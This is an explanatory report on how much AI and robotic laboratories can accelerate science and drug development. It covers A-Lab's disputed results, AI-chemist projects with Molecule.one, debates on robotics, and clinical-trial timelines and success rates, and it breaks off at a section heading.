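This explanation seems more plausible than Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally unable to make the leap. That claim rests mainly on one historical case. Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, considers the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance, though one that combined existing ideas.

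### When can a computer stand in for a measurement?

Three conditions seem to matter across these fields. The computer's input must determine the answer, at least approximately. There must be either equations that available computers can solve or many past measurements of the same kind. And people must be able to find out fairly soon when the computer is wrong.

| What the computer predicts | Does the input determine the answer? | What it can learn from | When reality can check it |
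|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein | Largely | About 170,000 measured structures | When a laboratory measures the structure |
| Weather next week | Largely, until small errors grow | About 40 years of global weather | Within days |
| A cell's response to a gene change | Only if the cell's state is known too | Few of the possible changes and cell types | After an experiment on cells |
| Stability of a crystal | Yes, but not its usefulness | About 48,000 known crystals, plus simulations | After someone makes it |
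| Gravity at the quantum scale | Unknown | Almost no direct data | Possibly never |

How accurate a prediction must be also depends on its use. Predictions that are too unreliable to act on without testing can still make most measurements unnecessary. Suppose one compound in 100 has a useful property, and a model selects 90% of the useful compounds and 5% of the rest. From 10,000 compounds it would select 585, of which 90 are useful. A laboratory that tested only those would need an average of 6.5 tests to find each useful compound instead of 100, even though most of the model's selections are wrong.

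The search becomes about 15 times as productive, but the model misses ten useful compounds. The best compound could be among them if it is unlike anything in the training data.

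## What happens when AI's proposals are tested in a laboratory?

AI can shorten the list of candidates worth testing, but researchers still have to make and measure them. The hit rate is the share of tested proposals that work in a physical experiment. A high hit rate may mean that the AI chose well, but it may also mean that people discarded the bad proposals first, that the targets were easy, or that researchers misread the results, as seems to have happened in the most famous early case.

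### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Its builders chose this method and took their targets from databases of computed crystals, with some help from GNoME's predictions. The AI proposed recipes, interpreted the measurements and tried again after a failure. In late 2023 Berkeley Lab announced that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of independent operation. A human researcher can spend months on a single new material, according to the announcement.

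Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reports that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day, which is 357 over 17 days, or nearly nine for each compound. Yan Zeng, who helped to build A-Lab, estimated that it is 50 to 100 times as efficient as a person. She also said that a person takes one or two days to do one or two of these experiments, which means A-Lab runs only about 10 to 40 times as many. Faster data analysis would have to account for the rest of her estimate.

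But the automated analysis was the weak point. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the reported products and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. One common problem was disorder. Each element had its own set of positions in the computed crystals, but in real samples two similar metals often share positions at random. Chemists already knew many of these mixed compounds. The ordered and mixed versions can produce similar X-ray patterns, so software looking for the ordered version may report a match when the sample is mixed.

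In a December 2026 report for the Chinese site IT Home, 张 says that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target materials, or 63%, rather than the earlier figure of 71%.

The robots may still have made many of the compounds on the list, which is useful even if the compounds weren't new. The misreadings matter more for what comes next, because a laboratory that plans its next experiment from its own analysis can be misled by its own errors. A-Lab still runs past midnight with nobody there, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

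### Ideas from Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them. It has no robots, and scientists supply the question and decide what to test. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) reports that *Nature* published a paper on the system in May 2026, alongside studies that used it on antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis (scarring).

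The work on antimicrobial resistance tested whether Co-Scientist could reach an answer that researchers already had. After years of work, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses, but they had not yet published this. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first.

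This doesn't show that two days of AI could have replaced years of work. Some of the pieces were already in the group's earlier papers, and without the experiments, nobody would have known that the top-ranked explanation was right and the others were wrong.

Guan and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for drug targets and tested drugs against them on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring. With so few targets, this could easily be luck. Even if only one in four of Co-Scientist's suggestions worked, testing three would produce at least two successes about 16% of the time. More evidence may come from outside Google, since Google DeepMind (2026) is making Co-Scientist available to individual researchers.

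### OpenAI's project with a robotic chemistry laboratory

OpenAI tried to have AI do more of the cycle. Its *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system with its own automated laboratory, built by the Polish start-up Molecule.one. People set the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the top-ranked ones.

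The best of the four concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms the carbon–nitrogen bonds found in many medicines. The reaction works badly with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules used in cancer drugs and antimicrobials. GPT-5.4 selected this problem and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, an idea that surprised the chemists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, TEMPO helps the bond form and suppresses a side reaction that destroys one of the starting materials.

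Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds and compared ten oxidants. Under the best conditions, the average yield (the share of starting material that becomes product) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. In the second round, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials, and the yield rose for 11 of them.

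OpenAI says that two of the other three proposals also worked, so three of the four succeeded. The chemists deserve part of the credit, because they chose the four. The result gives little idea of how many of the proposals they didn't choose would have worked.

The project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. People wrote the prompts, prepared reagents and corrected the experimental plans. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants. Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, describes the system as largely autonomous in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. OpenAI is more cautious and says the project doesn't show that AI can run a chemistry research programme from end to end.

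Four outside chemists read the preprint and supported the claim that the result was new, but they did not repeat the reactions. OpenAI itself calls replication by independent laboratories the stronger test, and this had not happened as of June.

### Thirty-one days with Gemini

Molecule.one ran a second project with Google DeepMind in October 2026. The primary report is the preprint *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, listed in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. The companies paired Maria with the model Gemini 4 Argon and asked for a new one-pot reaction that used promising reagents. A one-pot reaction takes place in a single container, which makes it cheaper because nobody has to move materials between containers.

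UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the AI chose a reaction and wrote a detailed plan within three days. The AI proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join directly, carbon to carbon. According to 张, Maria planned 384 reactions in 30 minutes on 12 October, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria's AI finished analysing the data six days after that.

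The first round went badly. Some promising intermediate products formed, but the nitrogen atom did not move. Chemists examined the products and found that two starting materials, used together in nearly all 384 reactions, reacted badly with each other. Neither the AI nor the people had foreseen this. One planned reaction did not combine them, and it worked.

After the chemists and the AI replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded. In the last round, six of seven complete one-pot reactions worked. By 1 November, the companies had concluded that the process worked with a wide range of starting materials.

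The wasted round illustrates DeBardeleben's warning that all the top proposals may share one mistaken assumption. Testing nearly 400 reactions with the same fatal flaw reveals little more than testing one. A pilot run of ten quite different reactions might have exposed the problem sooner, though it could easily have missed the one reaction that worked.

Google DeepMind and Molecule.one's project produced 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, according to Inc. Russia. But a compound can be missing from a catalogue because nobody wants it. The process uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. The trade report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* describes the discovery as reported by the two companies, which is fair because the evidence comes from their own preprint. According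 to the preprint, the AI misread some of the papers it cited.

### Proteins, with and without biologists

Anthropic's biology laboratory used Claude to study vaults, which are hollow protein barrels. Almost every cell in the human body contains them, but nobody knows their purpose. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list Thompson began in 2024, summarises the company's account. Claude searched 15 billion proteins and found vaults in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. It also designed the DNA for making them and analysed the microscope images. In under four months the team, none of whom had worked in structural biology before, had the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from a simple cell.

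One of Claude's ideas, which the team doubted, cut sample preparation from three days to 90 minutes. The team had the first structure 34 hours later, rather than weeks later. Estimates based on Amdahl's law leave out this kind of gain when they assume that the physical steps take a fixed time. Faster preparation would matter most to a group that has to prepare many samples one after another, because ten preparations would take 15 hours instead of a month.

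These are the company's claims, and one good idea is not enough to estimate how often Claude's ideas succeed. It is also hard to say how much time Claude saved, because no expert team worked on the same problem without it.

In a project on scorpion antivenom, five people at an investment research firm, with almost no background in biology, directed an internal Claude model to design proteins that would bind to scorpion toxins. The campaign ran for 64 hours and cost $49,997 in computing. Of the 211 designs that a laboratory made, 17 bound to their target, covering four of the five toxins. Computing cost about $2,900 per success, which is cheap, but that figure leaves out the cost of making and testing the proteins. Binding to a toxin is only the first requirement for an antivenom, which must also stop the toxin from harming an animal or a person.

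### What counts as a hit?

The hit rates in these projects range from under 1% to 86%, largely because people were counting different things.

| Project | What people counted | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, as first reported | Target compounds | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| A-Lab, as first reported | Experiments | 41 of about 357 | 11% |
| OpenAI and Molecule.one | Research proposals chosen by chemists | 3 of 4 | 75% |
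| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, first round | Reactions | 1 of 384 | 0.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, second round | Reactions | 37 of 96 | 39% |
| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, last round | Complete one-pot reactions | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Scorpion antivenom | Protein designs | 17 of 211 | 8% |

The low figures are not necessarily the worst results, because some proposals are much easier to test than others. Protein designs are cheap to make in bulk, so a hit rate of 8% may be plenty. That rate would be far too low for research proposals that can each occupy a laboratory for months. The rise from 0.3% to 86% within one project came mostly from what the chemists and the AI learned from the first failure.

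An AI could also get a high hit rate by proposing only slight variations on reactions that chemists already use. Most of them would work, but nobody would learn much. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 leading models from four providers the same scientific tasks and found that their hypotheses converged. They argue that training a model towards answers people like also trains it towards the consensus. The TEMPO idea is a counterexample because it surprised the chemists, but people picked it out from thousands of proposals.

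### What the novices were missing

All of these projects had skilled people nearby or a working robotic laboratory. In a randomised trial, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without either. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Some could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others.

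Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and it provides no direct evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But it does show that the AI of the time didn't enable most beginners to do the work.

A likely reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. Someone learning to grow cells can read that they should look healthy, but it takes practice to spot a problem a day before the cells die. It also takes practice to know how gently to handle them. Even if an AI explains each step correctly, a beginner may get it wrong without noticing anything to report to the AI. The trial can't prove that this was the cause, because some participants may have asked poor questions or received poor answers.

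Experts rely on tacit knowledge too. Bisht and colleagues list some things chemists know but rarely publish: which reagents vary between suppliers, which published recipes need an extra adjustment, and when a result looks too clean to be true. A model trained on published papers isn't exposed to most of this. An experienced chemist might have doubted A-Lab's matches because they looked too neat.

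Papers also leave out most failures, but this gap should be easier to fill. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The program then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions to make a new family of compounds. A robotic laboratory records its failures automatically, so the 384 reactions in DeepMind's first round could help train a model that avoids the same mistake.

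Some companies are building laboratories partly to produce training data for AI. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* describes one of them, Lila Sciences, which is betting that science is the last untapped source of such data. However, a laboratory robot records only what its instruments measure. Without a humidity sensor, for example, its data can't show that an experiment fails on damp days.

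### How much faster are automated laboratories?

Automation can greatly increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* lists the capacity of Maria's laboratory as 12,000 reactions a week, which would take a chemist running three reactions every working day about 16 years.

The gain in discoveries is much smaller than the gain in reactions run, because a chemist who could run only three reactions a day would choose them more carefully. The gain in project speed is smaller still. At full capacity, Maria could run all 10,080 TEMPO reactions in about six days and the first 384 reactions of the DeepMind project in five to six hours, but the projects took three months and one month respectively. Even infinitely fast robots would have saved only a small part of that time, unless the laboratory was running far below its current stated capacity.

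Much of the remaining time went to work around the experiments, such as choosing proposals, preparing reagents, finding out why reactions failed and repeating them by hand. Much of that work is thinking, which better AI could speed up. The robots could run other projects in the meantime. With enough chemists to look after the projects, the laboratory could in principle run 15 the size of the TEMPO one in three months. Michigan Public (2026) describes this arrangement at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, where people oversee one-armed robots in glass cases, each working on a separate project.

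Some steps are much harder to automate than others. Robots are good at moving small volumes of liquid between the wells of a standard plate. They have more trouble weighing out powders, which clump and stick, or shaking two liquids together and drawing off one layer, because each mixture behaves differently. A-Lab handles powders, but its builders designed it around a single kind of reaction.

Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, says that laboratory work is designed around people and automating one part tends to create a new bottleneck next to it. His company avoided some of this by building the laboratory and its AI together. Most laboratories can't start from scratch. Lila Sciences, for example, has used screen-reading AI models to operate equipment controlled by Windows 95 computers.

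Redesigning a step for robots can change what it measures. Maria works with microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre), which saves material and lets it test many combinations. But Byrski cautions that yields at this scale tend to be lower than in larger batches, and very small reactions can show effects that disappear at normal size. OpenAI's 14 repeats by hand were a check on these effects of scale.

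Even one manual step can cause long delays in an otherwise automated laboratory. Suppose a robot runs around the clock but needs help from a technician who works eight hours a day, Monday to Friday. If the robot gets stuck at a random time, it will wait about 15 hours on average. For a reaction that takes an hour, that wait would matter far more than the robot's speed. The laboratory could hire a night shift or schedule the manual steps for when the technician is there.

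### Will robots learn the rest?

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and has written a lot about robots, disagree about how soon machines could do all such physical work. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is their debate about when AI could sustain itself and grow if every human died. This would require machines to run the mines, power plants and chip factories as well as the computers. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

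Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that it is mainly their AI, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. He adds that human bodies last for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, however good its AI is.

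Lee's favourite comparison is with Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. The robots already worked well when he visited six years earlier, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, and suggests reliability, maintenance costs and thin profits. One company can't show how fast robots will spread in general, particularly in laboratories, where an hour of skilled work costs far more than a food delivery.

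Lee argues that the semiconductor industry depends on the tacit knowledge of thousands of people, who each know how to keep a particular machine working. If everyone in the industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

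Gemini and Maria recovered from a failed round of 384 reactions in less than two weeks through trial and error, although chemists found the cause of the failure. Trial and error also works much better when little is lost with each mistake. A laboratory can ruin hundreds of tiny reactions without much harm, but it can't waste hundreds of telescope runs or experiment repeatedly on a patient's only tissue sample.

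Science could speed up long before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra asks about a weaker milestone, in which people with cameras and earpieces do manual work while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. A crude version of the idea failed in Hong's trial, which used weaker models and had no robots to take over the difficult steps. The vault team did much better with newer AI, but they worked in a biology laboratory, while the trial's participants were novices.

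Both would change their minds if robots improved faster or more slowly than they expect. Cotra would look at the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots companies make, and Lee at the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. According to Thompson, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, can pipette liquid with a robotic hand. The same model sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate per action, a robot would complete a 30-action experiment without a mistake only about 29% of the time. Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in October and is expected to make at most a few thousand by the end of the year. These developments slightly favour Cotra's view, but they don't show repair costs, which Lee cares about most.

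Laboratories may not need humanoid robots. Lee expects that fixed, specialised robots will usually be cheaper, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns. He also points out that cheap robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example by giving them bigger knobs. This redesign is easier on a laboratory bench than in a mine, and Molecule.one has already done something similar by shrinking its reactions to a size that robots handle well.

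## How long does a laboratory result take to become a working treatment or product?

A new medicine usually takes well over ten years to get from a laboratory to patients, and most candidates never reach them. Much of that time comes after the laboratory work. The clinical stage, in which companies test a drug in people, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and collects data on the industry.

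### From target to patient

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, and test the best candidate on animals to look for harm and estimate a safe first dose for people. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the evidence. The company must also show that its factory can make every batch to the same standard.

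| Stage | Main question | Typical time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which molecule might work? | 3–5 years | Rarely published |
| Animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | 1–2 years | Rarely published |
| Phase I | Which doses can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does it help in a large comparison with a placebo or another drug? | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
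| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91.8% |

The times for the last four stages are 2011 to 2020 averages from BIO, an American trade association. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which used data on 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023. Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase I, about 473 reach phase II, 132 reach phase III and 67 are approved.

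That overall rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis. Part of the fall may reflect a sensible change in how companies use phase I. They used to treat it mainly as a safety check on healthy volunteers, but Chancellor says they now often include patients, look for early signs of benefit, and drop weak drugs before paying for bigger trials.

### Where do ten years go?

A clinical trial can't be shorter than the time the body takes to show whether the treatment works. A psoriasis drug can clear a patient's skin within 16 weeks, but a drug for scarred lungs may need a year to show a lasting effect, and a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease may need several years.

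Finding patients for a trial often takes longer than treating them. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. If each of a drug's three trials took 16.3 months to fill, enrolment alone would take about four of the ten years.

Drug development also pauses between trials while the drug's owner studies the results, raises money and prepares the next trial. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these pauses grew by three months.

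Regulatory review accounts for less of the delay than people might expect. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one. If it approved every drug the day it received the application, the 10.5 years of trials and review in the table would shrink by only about an eighth. But regulators also influence how long trials last and how many patients they need. These requirements are hard to separate from biological limits, because a three-month trial can't detect a side effect that takes nine months to appear.

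AI hasn't visibly shortened the clinical stage, which took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. However, a drug that completed a ten-year clinical stage in 2025 entered it around 2015, so these figures provide very little evidence about drugs people are designing with AI now.

### How Moderna did it in 340 days

On 13 January 2020, a few days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for a vaccine. The vaccine used mRNA molecules to instruct cells to make the virus's spike protein, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December that year.

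| Period in 2020 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Moderna made and checked a first batch, and the NIH prepared a trial |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Researchers looked for a safe dose that produced a strong immune response |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | About 30,000 people joined the phase III trial, and researchers waited for enough of them to fall ill |
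| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | The FDA reviewed the application |

Designing the sequence took less than 1% of the time between the genome and the authorisation, so a superhuman AI would have saved almost no time at that step. It could have saved more by predicting the right dose, but people would still have wanted to check the dose before giving it to thousands of volunteers.

A better vaccine would not have made the phase III trial much faster either. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. By the main analysis, 11 vaccinated people and 185 in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 11/185). Almost all the cases the researchers were waiting for came from the placebo group, so the wait depended mainly on how fast the virus was spreading. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed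 many more people or much more time.

The fast design also relied on years of earlier research. Scientists at the NIH and elsewhere had learned from work on the MERS virus how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna had already run human trials of mRNA vaccines against other viruses.

Moderna then overlapped steps that companies normally take one after another. It started phase II in May and phase III in July, each before the previous phase had finished. This is usually too risky, because if the earlier trial fails, the money spent on the later one is wasted. The US government took on much of the risk by paying for trials and ordering 100 million doses in August, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

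Recruitment was unusually easy too. Moderna enrolled its 30,000 volunteers in under three months, because almost any adult at risk of infection could be useful to the trial and many wanted to join. The FDA accepted safety data covering about two months after a typical participant's second dose, and did not give full approval until January 2022.

Manufacturing was the last constraint. Moderna signed a production deal with the Swiss company Lonza in May 2020, long before it had trial results. It still expected to supply only about 20 million doses to the United States by the end of 2020, whereas it shipped roughly 800 million worldwide in 2021. Most people who received the vaccine therefore waited months after its authorisation.

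Governments could pay companies to overlap trials and build factories early for treatments of other diseases, but they couldn't reproduce the conditions of an epidemic, in which a trial can give a clear result within months. A similar programme for Alzheimer's disease could save time on decisions, recruitment and manufacturing, but its trials would still have to run long enough for memory loss to appear.

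### Rentosertib, with an AI-chosen target

Rentosertib is the best test so far of a drug in which AI did much of the early work. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that the biotechnology company used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to generate molecules that block it.

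The developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for further testing. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical, so the saving was perhaps one and a half to three and a half years. One drug isn't enough to tell how much of the saving came from AI rather than from a good team or an easier problem than usual. People still had to make the molecules and test them in animals.

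In the phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the groups were equal in size, so each had about 18 people. The trial was mainly meant to test safety. Most patients tolerated the drug, though side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

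The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Patients begin to benefit noticeably from a change of about 80 millilitres.

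This is encouraging, but the groups were small. If one patient in a group of 18 had blown out half a litre less, the group's average would have fallen by 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

A much better test began on 9 September 2026, when the first patient took rentosertib in a phase III trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 centres in China. The main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the lead investigator as expecting approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial under favourable conditions, which would mean late 2029 at the earliest.

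Treatment takes up only one of those years. If the regulator's review takes about another year, finding patients and preparing and analysing the data will take up most of the remaining one or two. Healthy volunteers first took rentosertib around the start of 2022, so the clinical stage would last about eight years, several times longer than the discovery work that AI shortened.

### Zasocitinib, with a target everyone knew

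Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. In two phase III trials with 1,801 patients, more than half had at least a 90% improvement in their skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in another trial it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for the rival pill Sotyktu. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, has applied for US approval, and the FDA's decision is due in the first quarter of 2027.

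BioSpace says AI designed zasocitinib, but AI had a smaller role than it did with rentosertib. Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, which Sotyktu also targets, so AI didn't have to discover that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. The American company Nimbus designed the molecule with software from Schrödinger, which relies heavily on physical simulations of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion upfront.

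An approval would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but very little evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease. A success for rentosertib would be more informative because, according to its lead investigator, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

*AI in Drug Discovery* lists failures at three other companies. A Recursion drug showed limited efficacy, an Exscientia programme stopped after disappointing data from a competitor, and BenevolentAI made cuts after its lead drug did not work. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

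### Do AI's drugs succeed more often?

The first widely quoted analysis of drugs from companies built around AI, from 2024, found that about 80 to 90% succeeded in phase I, far above the industry's average, but only about 40% succeeded in phase II, close to the historical rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI did not seem to predict any better than people.

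Even the phase I result may partly reflect cautious choices. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The phase II figure was also very uncertain because few of the drugs had got that far. If the true success rate were 28%, for example, a group of ten drugs would still have four or more successes about 30% of the time.

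*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) is the closest thing to an update, though it uses different methods. It compares AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from companies of similar size. The AI-enabled drugs had a phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, substantially higher than the comparison group's. Their phase II success rate was about the same as that group's, and too few had finished phase III to analyse.

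The similar phase II rate is encouraging because if AI had merely helped weak drugs get through phase I, more of them should have failed in phase II. If success rates at the other stages matched Chancellor's figures, raising phase I success from 47.3% to 75% would raise overall success from 6.7% to 10.6%. However, Roland notes that the group of AI-enabled drugs was small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

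### Why the success rate may matter more than faster discovery

Suppose companies have enough money and patients to take 100 drugs into trials each year, and 10% eventually succeed, giving ten approvals a year. If AI cut three years from discovery, patients would get each drug three years sooner, but there would still be ten approvals a year once the pipeline had adjusted. If AI instead raised the success rate to 30%, there would be 30 approvals a year, even though each trial programme took as long as before.

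A higher success rate also makes each approval cheaper, because there are fewer failures to fund. At 10%, a company pays for ten programmes per approval on average, and at 30%, just over three. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that raising phase II success from the industry median to that of the top quarter of companies would save $383 million per approval.

For a single disease, a higher success rate can shorten the wait for a treatment because fewer failures come first. If researchers tried one idea at a time, and each failure took six years to discover and a success took ten years to reach patients, raising the success rate from 10% to 30% would cut the average wait from about 64 years to 24. In practice, companies test several ideas in parallel, but failures still cause some of this delay for diseases with few good ideas to test.

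A 30% success rate would require AI to become much better at biology. Even if every drug passed phase I, Chancellor's rates for the other stages would give an overall success rate of only 14%. With phase I success at Roland's 75%, phase II success would have to rise from 28% to 79% to reach 30% overall.

Success rates can also be a misleading target. Chancellor points out that a company could raise its own rate by developing only close copies of existing drugs, which would help few patients. Attempting something like a first treatment for Alzheimer's disease sometimes means accepting a lower rate.

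### What could shorten the trials?

Better early markers could save the most time when a disease progresses slowly. If a blood test taken after three months reliably predicted who would be alive in five years, a five-year trial could give an answer in three months. Doctors already use such a marker for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood shows fairly quickly whether a treatment is working. For most slow diseases, and for ageing, researchers would first have to find a marker and check that it is reliable.

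Trials could recruit patients faster without any new biology. In the example with three trials, halving the time to enrol patients would save about two years. AI can search medical records for suitable patients and help hospitals to start trials sooner. The IQVIA executive also expects it to shorten the gaps between trials by helping companies to prepare the next one earlier. He runs a business that sells this kind of help, but software could plausibly speed up paperwork and planning. It can't make patients agree to take part, and a rare disease may have too few patients.

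Regulators could also change how trials work. In an adaptive trial, researchers agree in advance on ways to change the study as results come in, such as dropping a dose that isn't working or adding patients. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* explores what would happen if such designs raised phase III success from 63% to a hypothesized 70–80%. Part of the gain would come from enrolling more patients when a drug's effect is smaller than expected, which makes a small effect easier to detect but doesn't improve the drug. The paper also cites a review in which inadequate efficacy caused 57% of failures among late-stage drugs, and better trial design can't make an ineffective drug work.

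### The case for caution

A drug can improve a marker of disease and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 people taking the drugs died, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Without that trial, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs for years.

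Promising phase II results are often misleading too. By Chancellor's figures, only about half of the drugs that enter phase III win approval. If regulators had approved them all after phase II, patients would have received roughly twice as many drugs, but the additional ones would have been those that currently fail or get dropped. Some of those would have worked, since companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, but many would have been useless or harmful.

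Waiting also harms people. Many patients with pulmonary fibrosis will die before rentosertib's trial ends, and some of them would reasonably accept a much greater risk than someone with mild psoriasis would. The argument for shorter trials is therefore strongest for fatal diseases without good treatments, especially if regulators can require companies to keep collecting data and withdraw drugs that don't work.

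A more capable AI would strengthen the argument for requiring less trial evidence only if people could verify that its predictions were reliable. They could best do this by recording its predictions before trials finish and comparing them with the results. If it correctly predicted the outcomes of hundreds of trials, including surprising failures, regulators would have good reason to ask for less evidence in similar cases.

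### A battery from laboratory to factory

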